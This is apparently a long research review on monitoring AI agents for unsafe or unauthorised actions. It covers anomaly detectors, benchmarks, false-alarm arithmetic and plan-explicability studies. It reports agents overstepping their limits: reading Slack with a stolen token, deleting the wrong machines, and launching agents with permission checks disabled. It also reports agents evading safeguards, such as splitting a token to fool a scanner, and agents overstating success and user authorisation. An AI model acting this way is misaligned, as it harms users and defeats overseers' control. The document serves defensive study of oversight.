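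The researchers began with expert runs from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments. They put an error into one step of each run and had a language model write the rest as if the error had happened. Since they knew which step they had altered, no one had to label it. This produced 31,742 abnormal runs, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the recorded type of error in 96.2% and its location in 94.5%.

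The abnormal runs were divided about equally among three types:

- Task failure, in which faulty reasoning or a wrong action ruins the task.
- Inefficiency, in which the agent completes the task but a shorter run would have had the same result.
- Unwarranted continuation, in which the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on these pairs. Its detection score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abnormal and normal runs. To count as locating an error, a model had to give the right step number and a description resembling the actual error. The researchers added the description because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the error.

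| Model | Recall | Macro-F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, untrained | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Training helped most with locating errors, but TrajAD still failed to locate the error in almost half the cases. An agent that went back to a point after the error would keep the error, and one that went back too far would repeat good work. The experiments didn't measure whether going back made any failing tasks succeed. They also included no large model, so they can't show how well a strong general-purpose judge would have done.

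Detection carried over well to a new kind of task. Leaving the simulated physical tasks out of training lowered macro-F1 on those tasks only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.1%. The location score fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%.

More training data didn't always help. The best detector was trained on 50,000 examples, reached a macro-F1 of 85.3% and located 61.0% of errors. Both scores were lower when the researchers used the full training set. A trained version of the larger Qwen3-8B reached a macro-F1 of only 79.0%, so model size was probably not the main limit.

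### Three meanings of abnormal

The three systems learn from different data and look for different things:

| System | Training data | What counts as abnormal | Source of abnormal test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | Normal runs and their tasks | Steps that don't suit the task or don't fit together | GPT-5 inserted steps, plus two outside datasets |
| TraceAegis | A log of one agent's normal runs | A unit missing from the log, or content that breaks a learned rule | Unsuitable tasks, false tool responses and wrong assignments |
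| TrajAD | Normal runs and altered copies | An error, a wasted step or a failure to stop | Altered steps, with a language model writing what followed |

These definitions lead to different verdicts on the invoice runs. Run A is abnormal by TrajAD's definition because a shorter run would have had the same result. The deletion in Run C is also an unnecessary step if the overseer looks only at whether the invoice was filed and Dana was told. A detector that followed this definition perfectly could therefore put the harmless Run A in the same category as the deletion. Run B would probably be hard for Trajectory Guard to detect, because a message has nearly the same meaning whichever address it is sent to.

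None of the definitions includes scope. If an agent visited last year's forbidden folder every week, those visits would be in the log that TraceAegis learns from, and the system would treat them as normal. TrajAD might mark such a visit as a wasted step, but not as a forbidden one. High scores on these tests are evidence that a detector can find unexpected or mistaken behaviour, which may or may not be unauthorised.

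### Do injected errors resemble real ones?

Researchers use synthetic anomalies because they can make thousands of them and know where each error is. But whoever makes the errors also decides what they look like. Advani prompted GPT-5 for steps that were in the right domain but inconsistent with the rest of the sequence, and acknowledges that relying on its anomalies risks circularity. Real unsafe actions, however, can fit the task well. In Qu and colleagues' tidying task, for example, deleting the live credentials was a coherent way to tidy up.

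In each of TrajAD's abnormal runs, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, while the normal run kept its original ending. The detector could therefore have learned to notice the change of writer as well as the error. The test on unfamiliar tasks doesn't rule this out, because the researchers made those abnormal runs in the same way.

Some of the same researchers later collected errors that agents had made on their own. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,264 unaltered runs by agents built on six models. A language model labelled problems such as an agent ignoring an error message or writing a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request. A detector trained on these labels had a recall of 0.81, a precision of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.73.

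That F1 is lowered by the small share of abnormal runs in the test set, 14.8%. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, the same detector would have had an F1 of about 0.86. So the higher scores on synthetic errors don't show that natural errors are harder to detect.

The detector's test results don't show that it recognises real problems, because the same language model labelled both the training runs and the test runs. The model's labels matched human labels on 93.3% of a sample of 300 runs. But people had judged only 25 of those runs abnormal, so labelling every run normal would have matched on 91.7%. The two human annotators agreed on 92.7% of the runs, so part of the difficulty is that people don't always agree on what counts as a problem.

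Untrained models tended to miss anomalies in TrajAD's altered runs, but GPT-5.4 flagged too many of the natural runs: 41.6%, nearly three times the share labelled abnormal. Adding a guide to the categories to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's F1 against the human labels from 0.29 to 0.56, and MiniMax-M3's from 0.30 to 0.70. Many of the original errors apparently occurred because the prompt didn't explain what the annotators meant by abnormal.

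*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated escape rooms with known answers. Teams of agents solved the puzzles while a program checked each action against the correct one. The paper compares 25 detection methods on the errors the agents made. The best method trained on labelled errors had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the best method trained only on normal actions and about 0.60 for the best method without any training examples.

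The 0.70 result is a reason for caution about Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis because they learn mainly from normal runs, though it came from a different, graph-based method. The hardest errors to detect were wrong choices about which puzzle to attempt next, with an average AUROC of 0.51. An agent that makes such a choice may carry out each later step correctly.

Success on one dataset may also not carry over to another. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs that includes attacks by planted instructions. They then tested the detectors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark of such attacks. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although one of the detectors had reached 0.996 when trained and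 tested within AgentDojo. This doesn't prove that Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis or TrajAD would fail in the same way, but none of those three papers includes a full test of this kind.

In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the ranking of detectors also changed as a smaller share of calls used tools seen in training, and it reversed once that share fell below about half. The detector that performs best in a trial may therefore not be the best one after an organisation connects its agent to new software.

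On the AgentDojo benchmark, a detector can score highly without recognising unsafe behaviour. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that 40 of the 51 tool names in its AgentDojo data appeared only in safe examples or only in unsafe ones. The benchmark's attack templates also put a particular pair of tags around planted text. These tags appeared in all 352 unsafe examples and in 321 of the 868 safe ones, so searching for them would catch every unsafe example, with a false alarm rate of 37%. A real attacker would have no reason to use the tags, and an agent that oversteps on its own initiative has no planted text in its record.

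### The missing test of plan distances

No published study appears to have reported how well a plain plan distance separates agent runs labelled safe from those labelled unsafe, although some studies have calculated such distances and others have labelled runs.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, calculated a plan distance for 2,646 real programming sessions. They sorted both the planned steps and the agent's actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and used

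Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where P is the plan, L is the log of actions, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both in the same order. They used this distance to study whether agents' final reports drift towards the original plan when the work has departed from it, which they found. The sessions had no labels for unsafe behaviour.

The formula would also need changing before anyone used it to find unsafe runs. Like in-order matching, it ignores steps the agent added, so all four invoice runs have a distance of 0.

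Choosing which plan to compare a session against is also difficult. In 535 sessions, the agent had both written a formal task list and described its next steps in prose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these two versions of the plan and found an average F1 of only 0.275. The task lists usually followed the user's request, while the prose plans came later and went into more detail about the code, so a session could be close to one and far from the other.

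The closest evidence from labelled runs is Zavrak's study of RAS-Eval, which compared 605 ordinary runs with 3,797 attacked ones. One detector received the tool names, the length of each response, and the arguments encoded as numbers that did not reflect their meaning. It had an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks absent from its training data. When it received embeddings of the arguments and responses instead, its AUROC rose to 0.92, and a simpler classifier reached 0.975 with similar information.

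These attacks mostly changed the content of calls and left the sequence of tools unchanged, so an edit distance on tool names would probably have done poorly. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that a process model built from past runs could not predict ordinary failures. But an attack that made the agent call unusual tools might be much easier to detect from the sequence.

In Zavrak's tests, the detector without content had an AUROC of 0.90 when runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test data, but only 0.64 when they could not. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could learn which tasks had many attacked runs without learning what an attack looks like. A test of plan distances would need to keep all runs of a task in either the training data or the test data.

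Even with access to content, the detector found just 37% of the 57 test runs in which the attacker changed only a tool's input. It found 87% of the runs in which both the input and the response changed. Run B, where only the recipient differs, resembles the harder, input-only runs. The high scores may also be partly due to writing style, because all the attacked runs came from one model and the ordinary runs from eight.

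RAS-Eval could still support a first direct test, since it has labelled runs and 80 shared tasks. Researchers could measure the distance from each attacked run to the nearest ordinary run of the same task, and compare it with the distances among the ordinary runs. Doing this once with tool names alone and once with arguments included would show how well a simple distance measure can distinguish attacked runs from ordinary ones.

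## How many alarms would be false in ordinary use?

Nearly half of the runs in Advani's test of Trajectory Guard were abnormal. Few people would keep using an agent that went wrong that often, so bad runs should be much rarer in ordinary use, and a larger share of the alarms will be false. The size of the effect follows from three quantities:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

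The numerator is the share of all runs that are bad and raise an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all runs that are acceptable but still raise an alarm.

### From test scores to false alarm rates

The published results for Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis don't include false alarm rates, but they contain enough to calculate them. Advani reports that Trajectory Guard had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 on the synthetic test, so it caught about 761 of the 836 abnormal runs. Those were 94% of its alarms, so about 49 alarms were false, which is 4.9% of the 1,000 normal runs. The same calculation gives about 9% for runs written as commands and 4% for structured tool calls.

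TraceAegis got its best result on the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, with a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963. Liu and colleagues used 300 abnormal runs, so the system caught 289 of them and raised about 10 false alarms. The reported accuracy of 0.965 is consistent with 300 normal runs, so the calculated false alarm rate would be about 3.3%.

The table shows what these rates would mean if bad runs were rarer. Apart from the top row, every figure is a calculation.

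| Prevalence of bad runs | Correct alarms, Trajectory Guard | Correct alarms, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| As in the tests | 94% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Suppose an organisation's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. Trajectory Guard would flag 91 of the bad runs and 4,895 of the acceptable ones. Catching all 100 bad runs would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 4.9% to about 0.09%.

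Neither test was large enough to show a rate that low. A detector that raised no false alarms on 300 normal runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 normal runs with no false alarms.

The calculated precision may be too low, because Advani chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. An overseer who expected few bad runs would choose a higher threshold, but Advani reports results for only one threshold, so the paper doesn't show how much that would help. However, the normal test runs came from the same collections as the training runs, so an agent given new kinds of legitimate work would probably cause more false alarms than the test did.

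### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. If there are two attempted break-ins a day and each affects about ten records, about 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack.

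Even if the system caught every attack, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only two-thirds of its alarms were correct. If it caught 70% of attacks, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 58% of its alarms would be correct at that rate. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, even if it caught every attack. Judging such figures without considering how common attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks.

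Axelsson then compared this target with published test results. Systems that flagged anything unusual had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, although their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis are closer to the systems that flagged anything unusual. A short list of forbidden calls is closer to a search for known patterns, and would probably raise fewer false alarms.

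Axelsson also suspected that tests understate false alarms when they use the same background traffic for training and testing, because the system is never tested on new, harmless traffic. That criticism applies equally to the agent detectors.

### How common are unauthorised actions in real traffic?

Axelsson had to guess the prevalence of break-ins. For AI agents, developers have begun to publish some figures, mostly about their own employees' use. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model write a new final turn for each conversation, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

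Severity 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at this level, about 1 in 1,600 tasks (0.063%). The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, about 1 in 740 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4. In one flagged case, a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications, and the agent took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

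Some of the monitor's flags may be wrong. The true prevalence equals the flag rate multiplied by the monitor's precision and divided by its sensitivity. If half the flags were false and the monitor missed half the bad cases, the two errors would cancel out and the true prevalence would equal the flag rate of 0.063%. If every flag were correct but the monitor missed half the bad cases, the true prevalence would be 0.126%. The flags also cover only the last turn of each task, so they leave out anything that went wrong earlier.

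Real use provides some support for the simulation. In its earlier system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used a similar method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity-3 actions more often than its predecessor, and monitoring of actual internal traffic showed an increase of similar size. The card describes the absolute rates only as low. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it cleaned up three others instead, killing active processes and possibly destroying unsaved work.

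Anthropic monitored internal use of its model Mythos 5.1 and found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response and a run can contain many, so this figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. If each run had 50 completions and every case fell in a different run, 0.01% of completions would be 0.5% of runs.

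Both companies' figures come from their own staff's work. Rates could be quite different for customers, or for agents that handle invoices instead of code. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as bad. In OpenAI's simulation, 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks were flagged at severity 1 or 2, often for something like overstating success. For an overseer who wanted to hear about those, about 1 in 7 tasks would count as bad, and a much larger share of the alarms would be correct.

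Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour produce much higher rates of it, and they don't estimate how common it is in ordinary use. The next table gives some of these rates from the GPT-6 Astra card. The warning and hacking tests used the models' highest reasoning setting.

| Provoking test | What counts as bad | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions | An unintended result, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
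| The same, with rules on when to ask for confirmation | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tasks interrupted by a warning or an access restriction | Trying to get round it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut nearby | A substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

The wording of a test's instructions can greatly change the rate it measures. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The agent attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

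An overseer who confused the two kinds of rate would badly misjudge how many alarms are correct. With Trajectory Guard's error rates and a prevalence of 3.4%, the rate in the office tasks, about 40% of alarms would be correct. At a prevalence of 0.063%, the rate in ordinary coding tasks, about 1.2% would be correct. The 40% and 1.2% figures are calculations.

Even if all 34 flags from OpenAI's monitor were wrong, its false alarm rate at severity 3 would be no more than about 0.063%, roughly an eightieth of the rate calculated for Trajectory Guard. So a monitor can have very few false alarms on realistic work, though we can't tell from the flag count how many bad actions it missed.

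### False alarms accumulate over a run

A monitor that checks every call has many chances to be wrong in a single run. If its false alarm rate per call is f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n acceptable calls is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the false-alarm rate is 1% per call and calls are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 calls is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and numbers of calls.

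| False alarm rate per call | 5 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% |

Anthropic's two-stage monitor for its coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Over 53 calls, the average number of steps Claude took in Mehta's program repairs, that rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 19% of runs.

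Prevalence is also lower per call than per run. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and a bad run contains one bad call among 50, then 1 call in 50,000 is bad, the same prevalence Axelsson assumed for log records. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 8% if those rates applied to whole runs, and about 0.2% if they applied to single calls.

Accumulated false alarms can also make a monitor look better than it is. With a 1% chance of a false alarm on each acceptable call, a monitor that never recognised a bad call would still raise an alarm in about 39% of 50-call runs with one bad call, because of the 49 acceptable calls. A test that credits any alarm in a bad run would count these false alarms as successes.

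The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A monitor that lacks the information that Dana reads mail at a private address may flag every message to her. Suppose that 5% of runs involve some unfamiliar but legitimate task, and that the monitor wrongly flags 20% of the calls in those runs and none in other runs. The false alarm rate is still 1% per call, but only about 5% of runs contain a false alarm, with an average of ten in each. In the extreme case, where all the calls in a run receive the same verdict, 1% of runs contain 50 false alarms and the rest have none.

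All these cases average 0.5 false alarms per 50-call run, but clustered alarms are easier to handle. An overseer can dismiss ten related alarms with one decision, and adding a missing fact to the reference may prevent the next batch. But repeated checks of a bad run are less useful, because a monitor that misjudges one call may misjudge the following ones for the same reason.

An overseer could avoid some of the accumulation of false alarms by judging the run as a whole, which also helps catch departures that no single call reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised fragments and later rejoined them. Each step could look acceptable on its own. But a verdict on the complete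 run comes too late to prevent the damage, so OpenAI's monitor reviews the trajectory as it grows. Because the monitor repeatedly judges much the same record, its errors are probably correlated.

### What people do when most alarms are false

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to frequent false alarms, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators lose all faith in a warning device by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such a system even if the alarms were few enough to investigate. He also repeats advice to intruders from a 1948 source, to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

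This evidence is indirect. Plant operators respond to alarms as part of their job, while someone who has delegated an invoice to an agent is probably busy with something else. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected only 3% of single actions. We would expect a rate that low if they had stopped reading the requests, but also if they read carefully and nearly all the requests were acceptable, so we can't tell from the rate whether they were paying attention.

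According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive for an organisation because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way. Waiting suits an agent's actions only when they are easy to undo or have not yet taken effect. An overseer can restore a deleted file from a backup the next day, but can't recall an email from an outsider's inbox.

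### A weak alarm followed by a cheap check

An alarm that is usually wrong still carries information. The formula for precision is easier to apply repeatedly when written with odds, the number of bad runs for each acceptable one:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity / false alarm rate)

For Trajectory Guard, the ratio in brackets is 0.91/0.049, or about 19. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, an alarm changes the odds that a run is bad from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 54. Those odds are too low to justify stopping the agent permanently, but they are a reason to check this run more closely than others.

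Suppose a slower second check examines only the flagged runs. Anthropic's monitor gives an idea of what such a check can achieve. From its published error rates, the second stage kept roughly 89% of the real cases that reached it and wrongly confirmed roughly 5% of the false alarms. Applying those two rates to Trajectory Guard's alarms gives this calculation for 100,000 runs:

| | Bad runs | Acceptable runs | Share that are bad |
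|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 91 | 4,895 | 1.8% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 81 | 245 | 25% |

If a person needed three minutes to review each alarm, the first set would take about 249 hours and the second about 16. The second set also comes with ten more missed runs, for a total of 19. The first check is still useful because, if the second check examined all 100,000 runs by itself, it would do 20 times as much work, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

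The result depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's rates come from single calls and a different first stage, and the runs that Trajectory Guard wrongly flags may be odd enough to mislead another monitor too. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 25% to about 8%. That share also depends on how common bad runs are. With the original rates, it would be 77% if 1 run in 100 were bad, and 3% if 1 in 10,000 were.

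The user can also act as the second check. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The delay is short when the user is at the keyboard, but a false alarm at midnight could waste a night's work. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the monitor.

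A person's attention also depends on how often the alarms are right, which the calculation ignores. Someone who received Trajectory Guard's alarms directly would see about 54 false ones for each real one, and might soon approve them all without reading. Filtering the alarms automatically first would reduce that to three false ones for each real one, but 75% false is still well above the 50% at which Axelsson expected operators to have stopped believing alarms.

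## Do plan distances predict what people find unexpected?

When a monitor's job is to report unexpected behaviour, the people who held the expectation should judge which of its alarms are false. A plan distance is therefore useful only if it matches their reactions. Robotics researchers have tested whether it does in a handful of small studies on explicable planning, in which a robot looks for a plan close to the one a human observer would expect.

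The robot's best plan can differ from the expected one because the observer doesn't know everything about the robot. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot has trouble crossing glass floors and takes a longer route to avoid them, while an observer who doesn't know this expects the direct route. The two routes have an action-set distance of 0.57, a causal-link distance of 0.86 and a state-sequence distance of 0.80. An explicable planner weighs such a distance against the cost of the plan by minimising

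cost(Q) + α × d(P, Q)

where P is the expected plan, Q is the robot's plan, and α determines how much extra cost the robot accepts to avoid puzzling people. A monitor needs only d(P, Q), but that number has to rise as people become more surprised.

### Explicable, predictable and legible

In their book on explainable planning, Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan explicable if it is close to one the observer expects. A plan is predictable if an observer who has seen the beginning can tell how it will continue, so its predictability score falls as the number of possible continuations rises. It is legible if it reveals the agent's goal to an observer who is unsure of it.

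A run can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the overseer in the invoice example doesn't mind whether the agent files the invoice or writes to Dana first. Both orders are explicable, but the overseer can't predict which call the agent will make after reading the email. Conversely, if an agent has opened nine of last year's ten folders, the overseer can predict that it will open the tenth, but may have no idea why.

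Legibility matters most to someone who sees the log without knowing the task, such as a security officer, because an overseer who set the task already knows the goal. Plan distances are mainly relevant to explicability, whose definition relies on closeness to an expected plan. Usage varies, though. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of these terms, describes predictability as explicability plus the requirement that the plan be easy to anticipate.

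### Learning the labels directly

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, found a way to estimate explicability without working out the expected plan. They assumed that people understand a plan by assigning each action to a task, such as "collect" or "store". If an observer can't assign an action to any task, the action is inexplicable. The explicability of a plan is then

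number of actions with a task label / total number of actions

Observers also say which task they expect next, and predictability depends on how often they are right. In one example, a rover picks up a resource and then moves away from the storage area. The observer can explain this move because the rover also has to inspect a site in that direction. But the rover then turns back without inspecting anything, and the observer leaves that action unlabelled. A monitor based on such labels could identify the action that people found puzzling, which isn't possible with a single distance for the whole run.

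The researchers trained a conditional random field to predict the labels. This is a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence while taking neighbouring labels into account. They first tried it on simulated rover plans, with labels from a rule they had written themselves. The predicted explicability was generally between 50% and 150% of the true value, so a plan with a true score of 0.6 would generally get a prediction between 0.3 and 0.9.

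They then tested the method with people and a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but all the blocks looked alike, so the plan that took the least effort sometimes included steps that seemed pointless. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems. They could explain 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% of those in the plans chosen with the learned labels. On average, they rated the comprehensibility of the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 and that of the other plans 9.65.

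The training labels came from 23 other problems, so the learned model worked for new problems and new observers. But the researchers chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The only task label was "building tower", so labelling was a yes-or-no judgement. An organisation would also need new labels for each kind of work, because labels for stacking blocks don't apply to handling invoices.

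### The driving and delivery studies

Kulkarni and colleagues asked whether plan distances could predict people's labels. They simulated a self-driving car and generated 40 plans for 16 driving problems, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. Twenty people with driving licences watched the plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. Each person rated eight plans, except one who rated seven, which gave 159 samples.

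To learn what people expected, the researchers asked the participants eight questions about how such a car should behave and turned the majority answers into a formal model. All 20 participants wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. Opinion was divided on two questions, including whether the car should always move over for a parked emergency vehicle or only when possible, so the researchers left those out of the model. The paper contradicts itself on another question. In its table, 15 of the 20 participants wanted the car to wait at a four-way stop until the junction was clear, but the text describes a model based on the opposite answer.

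A planner used this model to generate the expected plans. The researchers then calculated the action-set, causal-link and state-sequence distances between the car's plans and the expected ones. They fitted several statistical models to predict people's scores from these distances.

The second study used a robot that delivered parcels, electronic devices and drinks. Carrying a drink on the same tray as a device saves a trip but risks a spill. This time an expert wrote the model of what people expect, without a questionnaire. Two people labelled each plan, which gave 40 samples.

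The table gives each fit's R², the share of the variation in people's scores that the model accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average score.

| Model | How it combines the distances | Driving | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Adds them up, with a fixed weight for each | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | Combines simple models, each concentrating on earlier errors | 0.61 | 0.67 |
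| Decision tree | Asks a series of yes-or-no questions about them | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Suppose a monitor flags the 10% of runs that it predicts will surprise people most. If actual and predicted surprise both follow a bell curve, a monitor with an R² of 0.54 would catch roughly half of the 10% that people find most surprising. With an R² of 0.31 it would catch just over a third, and with 0.90 nearly four-fifths.

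### Do the fits hold for new plans?

The higher figures are probably too optimistic. Kulkarni and colleagues report the R² "after training process" and mention no held-out set (data not used to fit the model). A random forest can get a high R² on its training data even when the scores are largely random.

The small number of plans makes this more concerning. All ratings of a plan share the same three distances, so the 159 driving samples contain at most 40 different inputs, and the 40 delivery samples apparently contain about 20. Holding out ratings at random would be misleading, as it was with Zavrak's repeated tasks. A proper test would have to hold out whole plans, and preferably whole driving problems.

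The linear model is less likely to have fitted noise because it has only three weights. If each plan is treated as one observation, the usual correction for the number of weights lowers the model's R² from 0.54 to about 0.50 for driving and from 0.31 to about 0.19 for delivery.

The researchers tested their planner on new problems. It searched for the plan with the best predicted score, called the explicable plan, and new participants compared it with the lowest-cost plan. Ten people rated plans for 13 driving problems and gave the explicable plan a higher average score on every one. On seven of the 13, the explicable plan cost more, so a planner that considered only cost would never have chosen it. Nine people rated plans for eight delivery problems, and the explicable plans again scored higher.

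This is good evidence that the whole method can help a robot choose plans that people understand better. It is weaker evidence for the distances themselves, because the paper doesn't report how closely the predicted scores matched people's ratings on the new problems. Much of the improvement may have come from the model of what people expect, and a robot that copied an expected plan whenever it could might have done as well. The test also compared the best plan the search could find with one chosen without regard to the observer, whereas a monitor has to rank the ordinary runs in between.

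In the delivery study, some of the most efficient plans stacked cups on top of devices, and these got the lowest scores. The expert's model penalized risky actions like this heavily, so the expected plans avoided them. The distance could reflect the danger only because the model included that penalty. People may also have marked these actions down because they disapproved of the risk, even if they understood that stacking saved the robot a trip.

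### A signal given too late

One of the driving examples shows how a plan distance can fail to reflect a difference that people notice at once. The car changes lanes by making three small moves to the left. It turns on its left indicator before these moves in the explicable plan and after them in the inexplicable one.

Both plans contain the same actions, so their action-set distance is 0, but their edit distance is 0.50. If the relevant facts are the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans have nothing in common in each of the first three states and are identical in the last, so the state-sequence distance is 3/4 = 0.75. A software agent could make the same mistake by asking the user to confirm a message it has already sent.

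The scoring method also has a weakness here, because participants could mark an action as odd but could not mark a missing one. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the three moves are explicable and only the late signal is not, so the plan would score 3/4 = 0.75. The score stays perfect while the car changes lanes without signalling, and drops only at the late signal, when the manoeuvre is over. A monitor that relied on this score would raise the alarm too late.

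The researchers also note that adding an action to a plan can raise its score as well as lower it, since a later step may fit the plan better than the earlier ones. A monitor that checks a run in progress may therefore flag an agent whose next few calls would have reassured the overseer.

### Would a single threshold work?

The random forest's much better fit doesn't necessarily rule out a single threshold. Some of the improvement is probably due to fitting noise. The relationship between distance and surprise may also be curved, with surprise rising quickly at first and then levelling off. A linear model would fit such a curve badly, but a threshold would still work because a larger distance would always mean more surprise.

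A threshold on one distance fails if the effect of that distance depends on the others. For example, a large state-sequence distance might matter when the car does the right things in the wrong order, but not when it waits a little longer than expected. The monitor would then need a threshold on a combined score, such as the forest's prediction. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how the forest used the distances, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether the effect of one distance depends on the others. But the lane change shows that a threshold on action-set distance alone can't be enough, since no threshold separates two plans at distance 0.

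The best way to combine the distances may also differ between kinds of work. The decision tree did better than AdaBoost on driving but much worse on delivery. The researchers fitted models to each study separately and didn't test whether a model trained on one could predict scores in the other.

### What else could the agent have done?

All these measures assume that researchers know which plan people have in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that the nearest expected plan is only a stand-in, because nobody can observe which plan a person compares the agent's actions with.

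*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) argues that surprise also depends on what else the agent could have done. In its theory, an observer has one or more explanations of how the agent works, but allows that none of them may be right, perhaps because the agent has malfunctioned. Behaviour is explicable to the extent that the observer, after seeing it, still believes one of these explanations.

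Suppose an overseer is 99% sure that an agent is working normally. A malfunctioning agent would produce a certain run 1 time in 1,000, and a normal one would produce it 1 time in 10,000. After seeing the run, the overseer should put the chance of a malfunction at about 9%. Now suppose the agent has several better options, so a normal agent would choose this run only 1 time in 100,000. The chance of a malfunction rises to about 50%, although the run is no farther from the expected plan. Similarly, opening 200 emails one by one to find an invoice is more surprising if the agent has a search tool.

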